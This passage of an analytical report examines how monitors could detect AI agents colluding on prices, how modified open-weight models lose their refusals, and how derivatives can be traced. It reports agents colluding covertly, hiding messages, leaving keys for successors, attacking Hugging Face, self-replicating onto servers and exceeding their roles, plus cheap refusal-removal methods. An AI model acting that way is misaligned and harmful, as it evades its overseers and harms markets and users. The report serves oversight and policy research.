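Even an accurate index doesn't show why profits are high. Two copies of one model might both overestimate what customers will pay, set the same high price and earn 0.31 each without responding to each other. Very basic software can also push prices up, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). A low index doesn't rule out collusion either. Profits measured during a price war will look competitive or lower, although the war may be the punishment that keeps prices high the rest of the time.

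The index also can't measure harms that don't involve prices. For example, nobody could calculate a monopoly profit for the attack on Hugging Face. A measure like the one in *Colosseum* suits such cases better because it compares what the agents did with the goal they were supposed to pursue.

### Replacing one agent

An investigator can learn more about the cause by rerunning the market with one agent replaced by an independent one. If the sellers' high profits depend on how the two agents respond to each other, the swap should reduce them. In the example, a fall in profit from 0.31 to 0.23 would lower the index from 0.75 to about 0.08. If profits don't change, the more likely explanation is the market itself or a mistake in the estimate of competitive profit.

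Keppo and colleagues ran something close to this test. When they replaced one of the two patient agents with a Q-learning program, the price fell from 22% above the competitive level to between 2% and 8% above it. When they used a smaller language model instead, the price was still 21% above that level. A smaller model of the same kind is therefore not independent enough for this test.

The substitute also has to be competent. A seller that sets foolishly low prices would reduce its rival's profits whether or not the original pair had been colluding. Fish and colleagues screened their models by having each one set prices without a competitor, and an investigator could screen a substitute the same way. Adding a seller is less informative than replacing one. When Garra added a third seller with random prices, the two agents' prices fell below the competitive level, but Garra notes that this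 test can't separate the effect of disrupting their relationship from the effect of ordinary competition.

In a second swap, the investigator could test for a common cause by replacing one agent with a copy of the same model that has no memory of earlier rounds. If prices return to their old level almost at once, the two agents probably never needed to build up an arrangement, because the model tends to price that way against a copy of itself. The developer would then be the right party to contact first, since the same thing could be happening in every market where the model sets prices.

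These tests need a working copy of the agents and a realistic simulation of their market. An investigator could get both from a cooperative owner, but two firms that profit from high prices have little reason to help.

### Tools borrowed from competition law

Cartels are secret too, and competition authorities have developed ways to expose them. The best known is leniency, which spares the first member to confess from punishment. When the EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion for price-fixing in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues examine how such tools might work on AI agents. One proposal, by the economist Banerjee, would protect the first pricing agent to cut its price by guaranteeing its income if the others retaliate. In theory, every agent would rush to cut its price first, so the guarantee would never have to be paid.

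Offering leniency to agents that confess to collusion has serious weaknesses. An agent that has drifted into a high-price pattern may have no internal representation of the pattern, so it has nothing to confess. Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An owner can also reset an agent or replace it with a slightly altered copy, which removes the threat of future punishment.

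Offering leniency to the owners seems more promising, because they can be fined and usually have a reason to keep quiet. But an owner has to find out what its agents are doing before it can report them. Immunity is also worth little if the conduct is legal, as tacit coordination often is. Leniency would help most with explicit collusion, where an owner finds messages in its logs and fears that the other firm will report them first.

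Audits are better suited to agents than to people because an auditor can replay an episode, cut off a communication channel and see whether the coordination continues. Idowu and colleagues recommend holding some audits at random, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect one. The main limit is access. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* points out that when several suppliers' agents rig their bids in an auction, the buyer sees only well-formed offers and cannot inspect the suppliers' models. Each transcript may also look innocent by itself.

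Separating overseers from operators takes few resources and doesn't depend on how agents reason. The team that tunes agents for performance should not also decide when an alarm sounds. The same separation should apply to models used for oversight. For METR's analysis of the Hugging Face breach, a model from a different developer would have been a safer choice than one that had taken part in the attack.

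Rotation means regularly changing the agents' models, their partners or the systems that oversee them, so that stable partnerships cannot form. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that rotation will achieve little if the new model is only a larger or smaller version of the old one. It can also fail if agents leave keys or code behind for their successors, as they did at OpenAI. An operator who rotates agents should also save a copy of their shared storage for investigators and then clear it.

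In Garra's experiment, a warning that the market was being monitored cut the price index from 0.57 to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge cut it to 0.08, although the agents never learned the rule and saw only their reduced profits. These results are preliminary because the experiment used a single model and seven runs per condition. The penalty also relied on knowing the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

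### Agents that belong to different organisations

Most of these tools assume that someone has authority over all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments into three types by whether this is true. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents to a shared platform and accept its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge.

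For agents with the same owner, the framework suggests limiting free-form messages between them and reviewing their reasoning as well as their output. It cautions against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor flags, because this could teach them to coordinate less visibly.

Under the framework, a shared platform's rules would require every participant to use these controls, since an owner that profits from collusion is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. Participants would also share monitoring data with the platform, which would watch for prices or bids that move together and could suspend the agents involved. The port in the freight example could do this because it runs the booking system and sets the terms on which agents use it.

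Automatic suspension is also risky. If fuel becomes more expensive, every honest carrier's agent may raise its price in the same hour, and suspending them all would shut down the market over a normal price change. Matching prices are a good reason to start an inquiry, but it would be safer to check for a common cause before suspending anyone, unless the harm is growing quickly.

Monitoring is weakest in open environments, where no platform can impose rules or collect everyone's data. A monitor there would depend on reports from victims and from owners who chose to cooperate.

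### What a collusion report should contain

The table shows what the port might put in a report about the two agents. The figures are invented.

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents | Two booking agents, identified by their account names |
| Models | One may be a derivative of an open-weight model from country A; the other is unknown |
| Owners | A freight broker in country B and a second shipping firm |
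| Channel | The port's slot-release function; no messages found |
| Permission | The port allows single swaps but not standing arrangements |
| Joint effect | The second agent took 35 of the 40 slots that the broker's agent released |
| Who was harmed | Other shippers, whose average wait rose from two days to five |
| Evidence against coincidence | See below |

The last entry needs the most care. If 20 agents compete equally for each released slot, each should get about two out of 40. Luck can't explain a total of 35, but a common cause could. Both agents might run on the same model and check the system at the same minute each night, so that one is always the first to claim a slot the other releases.

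The port could test this without the owners' help by hiding, for a week, which agent had released each slot. If the swaps continued, shared timing would be a good explanation. If they stopped, the agents had probably been recognising each other. Idowu and colleagues suggest hiding agents' identities to prevent collusion, and doing so can also test for it.

A report should also state whether the agents run on the same model, because agents that do are much more likely to make identical mistakes. A victim will rarely know this. Mint's columnist argues for records of who deployed which agents. A monitor with access to those records, or to agent identifiers and shared logs, could fill in the missing entries later. A victim can usually describe the joint effect and the harm on the first day, and those two entries should be enough to open a case.

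## How modifying an open-weight model changes its risk

The freight broker changed the model from country A in two ways. Fine-tuning made it bargain harder and removed some of its refusals, and a web browser let it act on the port's booking system. Only the fine-tuning altered the weights, so a registry that recorded only altered weights would not have included the browser, even though the agent could not have reached the port without it.

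### What people do to a released model

The table gives the typical effects of five common modifications. Individual cases vary a good deal.

| Modification | Refusals | Skills | Capacity to act | Hardware needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new examples | Can weaken or disappear, sometimes by accident | Can improve in the chosen subject | Can improve if the training includes tools | Same |
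| Merging the weights of related models | Can be as weak as those of the weakest model | Can combine | Little direct change | About the same |
| Compression | May shift slightly | Usually fall a little | Little direct change | Much less |
| Training on another model's outputs | Depend on the outputs | Can approach the other model's on similar tasks | Can improve | Less, if a small model learns to do a large one's work |
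| Adding tools | Often less reliable | Same, but the model can look things up | Large increase | Slightly more |

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training with small, apparently harmless changes. Standard tests often missed the damage. Fine-tuning on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure computer code.

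Merging combines the weights of models that usually descend from a common ancestor, and it needs little or no training. Someone could merge a model that is good at chemistry with one that is good at coding without realising that one of them no longer refuses harmful requests, and the merged model may not refuse them either. *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues on merging and safety, describes this danger.

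Compression mostly affects who can run a model. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes, but only 50 gigabytes if each takes half a byte. The first version needs three 80-gigabyte chips, and the second needs one.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can pass on skills cheaply, but it doesn't always work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by a more advanced internal model, but gpt-oss's hacking scores did not improve.

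### The safeguards that stay behind

The filters, usage logs and account bans that protect a closed model all depend on the provider's servers. None of them apply when someone runs a model's weights privately, and that person can also keep using the old version after the developer releases a corrected one.

The only safeguards that come with a downloaded model are those trained into it, and whoever downloads it can change them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't act on a breach until it discovers it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

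According to the *Second Key Update*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that open weights can also create problems for closed models, because attackers can study an open model for as long as they like and then try what they find on similar closed ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

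Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then modified the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

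Researchers first produced a version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, that almost never refused an unsafe request and kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained the model further with a web browser and specialist data. The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

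The hacking version was trained on 264 practice challenges. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, it scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored lower than o3. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every model failed completely without hints. Most failures happened because the agents managed their time badly, struggled with their tools or gave up too soon, and few were due to a lack of hacking knowledge.

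OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The study is good evidence about gpt-oss, but weaker evidence about today's open-weight models. OpenAI had a stake in the result, although Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the danger, including small training sets and simple tools. The study's age is a bigger problem. Weak general skills as an agent held back the hacking version, and models have since improved a lot in this area. In Palisade's tests of May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, broke into a server and started a working copy of itself in a third of its runs.

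The study still set a higher standard than other open-weight releases of the time. According to Wallace and colleagues, the developers of those other models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of how a modified version would behave. Real attackers may also have much less money than the one OpenAI imagined, since Özcan and colleagues note that fine-tuning can change a model's outputs with minimal cost and effort.

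### How long tamper-resistant training holds

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. They usually measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. Papers that propose a defence often report that it lasts for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this discrepancy as a crisis of evaluation and offers a common test that applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 models.

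Many of these defences are applied after training. Unlearning methods, for example, try to erase dangerous knowledge from the model, but the *Second Key Update* reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their effect.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats before training, so that models would not learn it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on the filtered text and some on ordinary text. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

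The researchers then attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added later, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best later defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

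This is the strongest result so far, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars to rent. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend thousands of times as much. The models were also small, so it is unclear how well filtering would protect a leading model.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. A second defence blocked this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Web access could therefore make up for much of what a filter removes. The added danger is limited, though, because a person could usually find the same passage without the model.

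OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the idea. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The two findings are compatible because a model may learn most of a subject from half of the documents about it.

Filtering also works poorly against some risks. A model can be useful to most people without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but a coding model has to understand how software fails to help programmers repair it. No list of forbidden terms would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which depended on ordinary programming skill and persistence.

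### How far open-weight models lag behind

A new capability usually appears first in a closed model. Defenders have roughly until an open-weight model matches it to prepare for versions without safeguards. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag between closed and open-weight models at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues recount. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is about four months. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks and put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

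Suppose that on 1 March a company starts selling a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. On AISI's figures, anyone could download a similar model between July and October. That gap is long enough to repair known flaws in widely used programs, but probably too short to pass a law or replace a hospital's old equipment.

Defenders would have more time to prepare if they heard about the capability before the product went on sale. Companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them. If the company in the example had told a monitor in January, the shortest preparation time would have been six months instead of four.

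A single lag figure can be too low or too high. Developers may train a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in practice. Someone can also fine-tune a model to a high standard in one dangerous subject while its general score stays well behind. AISI's estimate is more useful to a monitor than a general index because it concerns a specific danger, although its sample of two models is small.

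### What a modified model adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a derivative model, the comparison should include the original and any similar models that people could modify in the same way. If thirty versions of a model with its refusals removed are already online, another one adds almost no risk. The first version small enough to run on a laptop could add much more, even if it has no new capabilities, because many more people can use it.

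OpenAI gave marginal risk considerable weight when it decided to release gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. However, Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the worst-case training, and they acknowledge that this understates what the other models could do. If they had trained the others too, the marginal risk of gpt-oss would probably have looked smaller, but the total risk from open-weight models would have looked larger.

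A low marginal risk is not enough to make a release safe. Suppose experts agree that a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Every developer follows a rule that a new release may raise the best score by no more than 3 points. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best score is 61, even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual rise and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

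An absolute limit would prevent the gradual rise, but only if all the leading developers observed it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, with very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### The arguments for and against open release

The case for openness is strong because outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without a company's permission. METR's investigators could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so they had to rely largely on records from OpenAI. With open weights, they could have tested their explanations directly.

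Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face's investigators used one to analyse the attack after commercial models refused. A hospital or ministry can run such a model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to an outside company.

The third argument is about power. If only a few firms hold advanced models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes, and a customer abroad could lose access through a decision it had no say in. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let people with little money adapt a model to a neglected language or a local need. The economic evidence is mostly indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite a study that projects open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight models themselves.

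The main argument against release is that a company can't take a model back once it is published, whereas it can always publish a withheld model later. Waiting therefore has some value whenever better tests or defences are on the way. The argument matters most for models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Governments could plausibly monitor the large clusters used for training, but after a release they would have to monitor small ones as well.

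Withholding a model also does permanent harm, because a year of missed medical or security research can't be recovered. With a lag of about four months, one company withholding its model may achieve little unless its competitors do the same.

The balance between the benefits and risks of openness depends mostly on the model. The benefits probably outweigh the risks if the model would not be dangerous even after determined modification. When a model might become dangerous, developers have good reason to test altered versions first and release it in stages, beginning with outside testers and people who defend computer systems, because they cannot recall weights once they are public. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers like these, in which developers open a model further as the evidence of its safety improves. Staged release can still fail if the weights leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model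 did in 2023, about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers.

### Agents that nobody tries to control

Most research on controlling AI agents assumes an operator who wants to control them. But anyone who downloads a capable model can run it as an agent with no sandbox, no monitoring and no limits on its permissions, and with enough users, somebody probably will. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but models at the time were poor agents.

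The operator may be merely careless, as the freight broker was. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, instructions and surrounding software made a hundredfold difference, which suggests that ordinary precautions can matter a great deal. A careless operator of an open-weight model may leave them out. The factor could be very different for other models and tasks, but there is little reason to think that precautions would make no difference.

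The replication tests with Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2 suggest that current open-weight models could cause limited harm by replicating. But the targets were easy and nobody was looking for the copies, so the argument is that the risk is growing, not that it could cause a catastrophe today.

The risk could grow quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, was already on sale in July 2026. If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills should be available by about February 2027.

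Some researchers worry less about open-weight models because AI companies should encounter dangerous behaviour first, warn everyone else and have stronger models for defence. Events in 2026 gave this view mixed support. OpenAI encountered agents improvising a message board before anyone reported similar behaviour in an open-weight model, but the public learned of the board in OpenAI's training runs 85 days after it began. If open-weight models lag the companies' strongest models by four months, a delay that long uses up about 70% of the time available to prepare.

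A lack of computing power partly limits the harm careless users can do. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, but the largest open-weight models, which Barnett puts at one terabyte, need at least 13 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. At $170–340 per chip each week, 13 chips cost roughly $2,200–4,400 a week. A small company could afford that, but most hobbyists could not for long. One set of chips can serve several agents at once, but running tens of thousands of agents for days, as OpenAI did, would cost far more.

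Computing power therefore limits the number of agents, but a single agent can still do damage. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found the exposed credentials and extracted the first internal data, although it had help from the message board. Compressing the model to store each weight in half the space would also cut the number of chips needed from 13 to seven.

The reply also assumes that people who take no precautions lack money. But a company that already rents a large cluster for its ordinary business could run hundreds of agents on an open-weight model and be as careless as a hobbyist.

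## Keeping track of modified models after release

When researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, its derivatives may share the flaw, and a monitor would want to find them and warn the people who run them. If a modified model causes harm, investigators also want to know which model it was based on. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in circulation. Several methods exist, but most need access to the model's file.

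### What uploaders declare

The simplest way to find out which model a modified model came from is to read what the uploader wrote. Hugging Face, the largest public site for hosting models, lets uploaders name this parent model on the modified model's page. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking these claims, counts 2.9 million repositories on the site in July 2026 and describes the parent field as optional, unverified and often missing. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to correct the entries by hand. Because a declaration is only text, further training can't damage it, but the uploader may forget to make one, get it wrong or lie.

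Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. One tree starts with an IBM language model that has 146 descendants. Eighteen are direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some family lines elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

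Licence terms often change when a model is modified. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found that 14.98% of children had a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts what people may use a model for. The parent's terms may allow some of these changes, but people who download the child may never learn that the original developer prohibited a use.

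Users also tend to get less information about a modified model than about the original, even though the original's test results may no longer apply. About 67% of the models have a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model's uses, tests and risks. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as those of the models derived from it, and about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them.

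The study covers only declared relationships, so the real families are probably larger. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to commit crimes has a good reason to leave the parent field empty.

### Evidence in the model itself

An investigator who has the weights of both a modified model and its suspected parent can compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the modified model's weights stay close to its parent's. The modelDNA tool reads 100–300 megabytes from a model with 7 billion weights, roughly 1–2% of the file if each weight takes two bytes. If a model was made by merging several parents, the tool can also estimate the proportion of each. In September 2024, volunteers compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its developer had promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that the claims did not hold up.

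Comparing weights becomes less reliable the more a model has been modified. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on Meta's Llama-2-7b and six models that developers had made by training it further for purposes such as finance, mathematics and coding. Two methods gave clearly lower similarity scores for some of the six. One of these two could not handle models compressed with GPTQ, a common technique, because GPTQ stores the weights in an incompatible form. This is a serious gap because so many derivatives are compressed copies. The paper's own method, which tracks how a model's internal computation unfolds, gave all six models scores close to 1, the value for a perfect match. Independent tests would make this result more convincing.

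Behavioural fingerprints compare how two models respond to the same questions. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses 250 fixed factual questions and lists the words each model favours internally as it prepares its answer. The score is the number of words that appear in both lists, divided by the number of different words across the two lists. If each list has ten words and six appear in both, there are 14 different words and the score is 6/14, or 0.43. Models documented as more closely related score higher, even when their designs differ. But models with no common parent may also score highly if they learned from much the same text, and evidence from outputs cannot reliably establish exact parentage, according to *TokenPrint*. The method is therefore better for finding models that might be related than for proving that one was derived from another.

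A model can also have two parents of different kinds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started with weights from Alibaba's Qwen and was then trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. *AttnDiff* (2026), which tests another fingerprinting method, treats Qwen as the parent. A monitor would want to record both, because the model could have inherited a flaw from Qwen's weights or unwanted behavior from R1's outputs.

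Before release, a developer can make a model easier to trace by adding a watermark to the model or to the text it produces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that current watermarks in outputs can become undetectable after the model is compressed, fine-tuned, merged or pruned (has parts of its network removed). People routinely modify models in these ways. Everyone who downloads a public file also gets the same watermark, so watermarks could be more useful in a staged release, where each approved tester could receive a differently marked copy. If Meta had done this with the first Llama model, it might have been able to identify who leaked the weights.

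Developers can also keep cryptographic records that prove how they trained a model. These records help honest developers show where a model came from, but nobody hiding a model's origin would supply one.

Any of these methods can wrongly match a model to a parent, and *AttnDiff* warns that such mistakes could lead to legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers. Even if a fingerprint wrongly matches only one unrelated model in 1,000, checking 100,000 unrelated models against a single parent will produce about 100 false matches. A person should therefore review a match before anyone acts on it.

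### Who becomes responsible after a modification

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

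If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is then 1 × 10²⁵. Somebody removes the model's refusals by training it on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them ten times, which makes ten million tokens. The Commission's guidelines approximate training computation as 6 × weights × tokens:

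6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 1.7 million times below the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on nearly 17 trillion tokens.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The Commission's earlier draft set it at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The fine-tune in the example used 500 times less computation. A threshold low enough to include it would also include a very large number of harmless ones, because removing refusals takes no more computation than teaching a model to write in a company's house style.

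A regulator could argue that removing refusals makes a significant difference to systemic risk, regardless of how much computation it uses. The guidelines leave some room for this argument because the one-third criterion is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it ties those circumstances to the one-third criterion. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

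The Commission reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk. This suggests that smaller modifications remain part of the original provider's risk assessment. That division of responsibility is sensible for the removal of refusals, because a developer can foresee it and test for it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the original developer usually doesn't know who has made which derivative.

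The guidelines may treat merging quite differently. When a model combines existing weights, they count the computation used to produce those weights toward the new model's total. Read literally, this means someone could cross the threshold within minutes by merging two very large models on one computer. It is unclear whether the Commission intends that, especially when the two models share an ancestor and most of their training.

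The one-third criterion seems to be unchanged. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, and the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the rule on those who modify models. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that the approach may change.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the ban depends on what a system does, regardless of how much computation went into modifying it, it is a better precedent for dealing with small, dangerous fine-tunes.

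A monitor that relied on the one-third rule would hear mainly about large companies' retraining projects. It could receive no notifications for a year while thousands of people published modified models with the refusals removed.

### A feasible programme

A monitor could start by registering the most widely used open-weight models, storing a fingerprint of each one, and asking hosting platforms to compare new uploads with those fingerprints. This would find undeclared derivatives, at least those that have not changed too much from the models they were derived from. Reading 200 megabytes from each of 100,000 models comes to 20 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks.

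The monitor would then rank the derivatives by both downloads and capability, since either measure can mislead when used alone. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures, which poses little danger. Özcan and colleagues observe that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so models with similar download counts can have very different abilities. The monitor could also group compressed copies of the same model and test one from each group first. Otherwise it might spend most of its budget on near-duplicates.

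The next step is to retest a random sample of derivatives, checking whether each still refuses dangerous requests and how its skills compare with its parent model's. If 1% of derivatives are dangerous, the sample needs at least 299 models to have a 95% chance of including one, since the chance of missing them all is then 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The required sample grows quickly if dangerous models are rarer.

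| Share of derivatives that are dangerous | Random draws for a 95% chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the test never misses a dangerous model. If it detects only 80% of them, the monitor needs 373 draws instead of 299. Even with a perfect test, if 100 of 10,000 derivatives were dangerous, 299 random draws would find only three of the 100 on average.

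Targeted sampling does better than random sampling because there are often clues that a derivative is dangerous. The uploader may advertise that the model never refuses, or leave the parent field empty when the fingerprint clearly matches a registered model. Suppose such clues narrow the 10,000 derivatives to 500, which include 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. Because 12% of this group is dangerous, 24 draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 299 draws would find about 36.

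The monitor should still draw part of its sample at random. In this example, targeted sampling would never find the 40 dangerous models among the other 9,500. Random draws also show whether the overall share of dangerous models is rising. A targeted sample can't show this, because the clues it relies on change as uploaders learn to avoid them.

When a modified model fails the retest, the monitor would warn the host and send it the test results and the evidence identifying the original model. The uploader should normally have a chance to reply first, unless the danger is severe.

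### What hosting platforms already do

Hugging Face lets users flag a model, and it can restrict access to the model or take it down. In 2022, it cut off access to GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum. By then, people had downloaded copies. The company also scans uploaded files for malicious code, but the scan doesn't examine how a model would behave.

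The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to give uploaders reasons if they restrict that content. It does not require them to search everything they host. A model that never refuses a request is usually legal, so a host could lawfully ignore a monitor's warning about one.

A monitor would need an agreement with each host on how quickly the host must respond and what it should do. The host could remove the model, add a warning to its page or require people to request access. If the host removes a model, it should keep the fingerprint so that it can recognise the same file under a new name.

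### The burden on small developers

Many derivatives come from hobbyists and small teams, who have no compliance staff. Requiring a safety report for every upload would probably produce more of the automatic text that already fills many model cards. Hosts can fingerprint models without asking uploaders for anything. The monitor could wait until a derivative becomes popular or fails a test, and then ask only about the parent model, the training data and any deliberate change to the refusals. The EU similarly requires modifiers who do become providers to document only their modification.

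Retesting also costs money, and a small developer should not have to pay for it. The monitor or the developers of the registered parent models could pay instead, although charging those developers would give companies another reason not to publish their weights.

### What the programme would miss

The programme covers only models that somebody uploads to a participating host. A person can modify a model at home and use it there or share it privately. Hosts outside the programme could attract the uploads that participating hosts remove. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because a company that downloads a model once can serve it to a million customers.

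Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open-weight models after release, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards beforehand. That is good advice, but it doesn't help find the modified models that already exist.

The programme would miss the freight broker's model because the broker never uploaded its fine-tuned version. The registry would show only one more download of a popular model. A monitor could learn of the derivative only from signals the running agent gives off or from the port's complaint.

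## Where a monitor's information would come from

The freight broker's agent left records in several places. The broker's computer logged the agent's instructions, any company that rented computing power to the broker sent a bill, and the port has a list of bookings. The most detailed records are usually the hardest for an outsider to see.

In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues mapped the records that might reveal an AI system outside human control. They borrowed from open-source intelligence, the practice of drawing conclusions from information collected without secret methods, and from cyber threat intelligence, the study of how attackers work. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety.

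The study uses two threat models. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers money, computing power and copies of itself. In the other, which the team calls institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent wide access and the agent slowly exceeds its role while offering plausible explanations. An escaped agent has to get what it needs from outsiders, so some of them should notice something. In institutional compromise, outsiders may see only side effects, such as a ministry buying from fewer and fewer suppliers, because the agent's authorised access already gives it what it needs.

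### Logs kept by developers and operators

A developer that runs its own model can record the prompts, the chain of thought, and each use of a tool and its result. This record shows more clearly than any other source what people told an agent to do and what it did instead. But when one company supplies the model and another runs the agent, each may hold only part of the record. The table adapts four arrangements that Bollinger and colleagues describe.

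| How the agent runs | Who has the record of its reasoning | Who has the record of its actions | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
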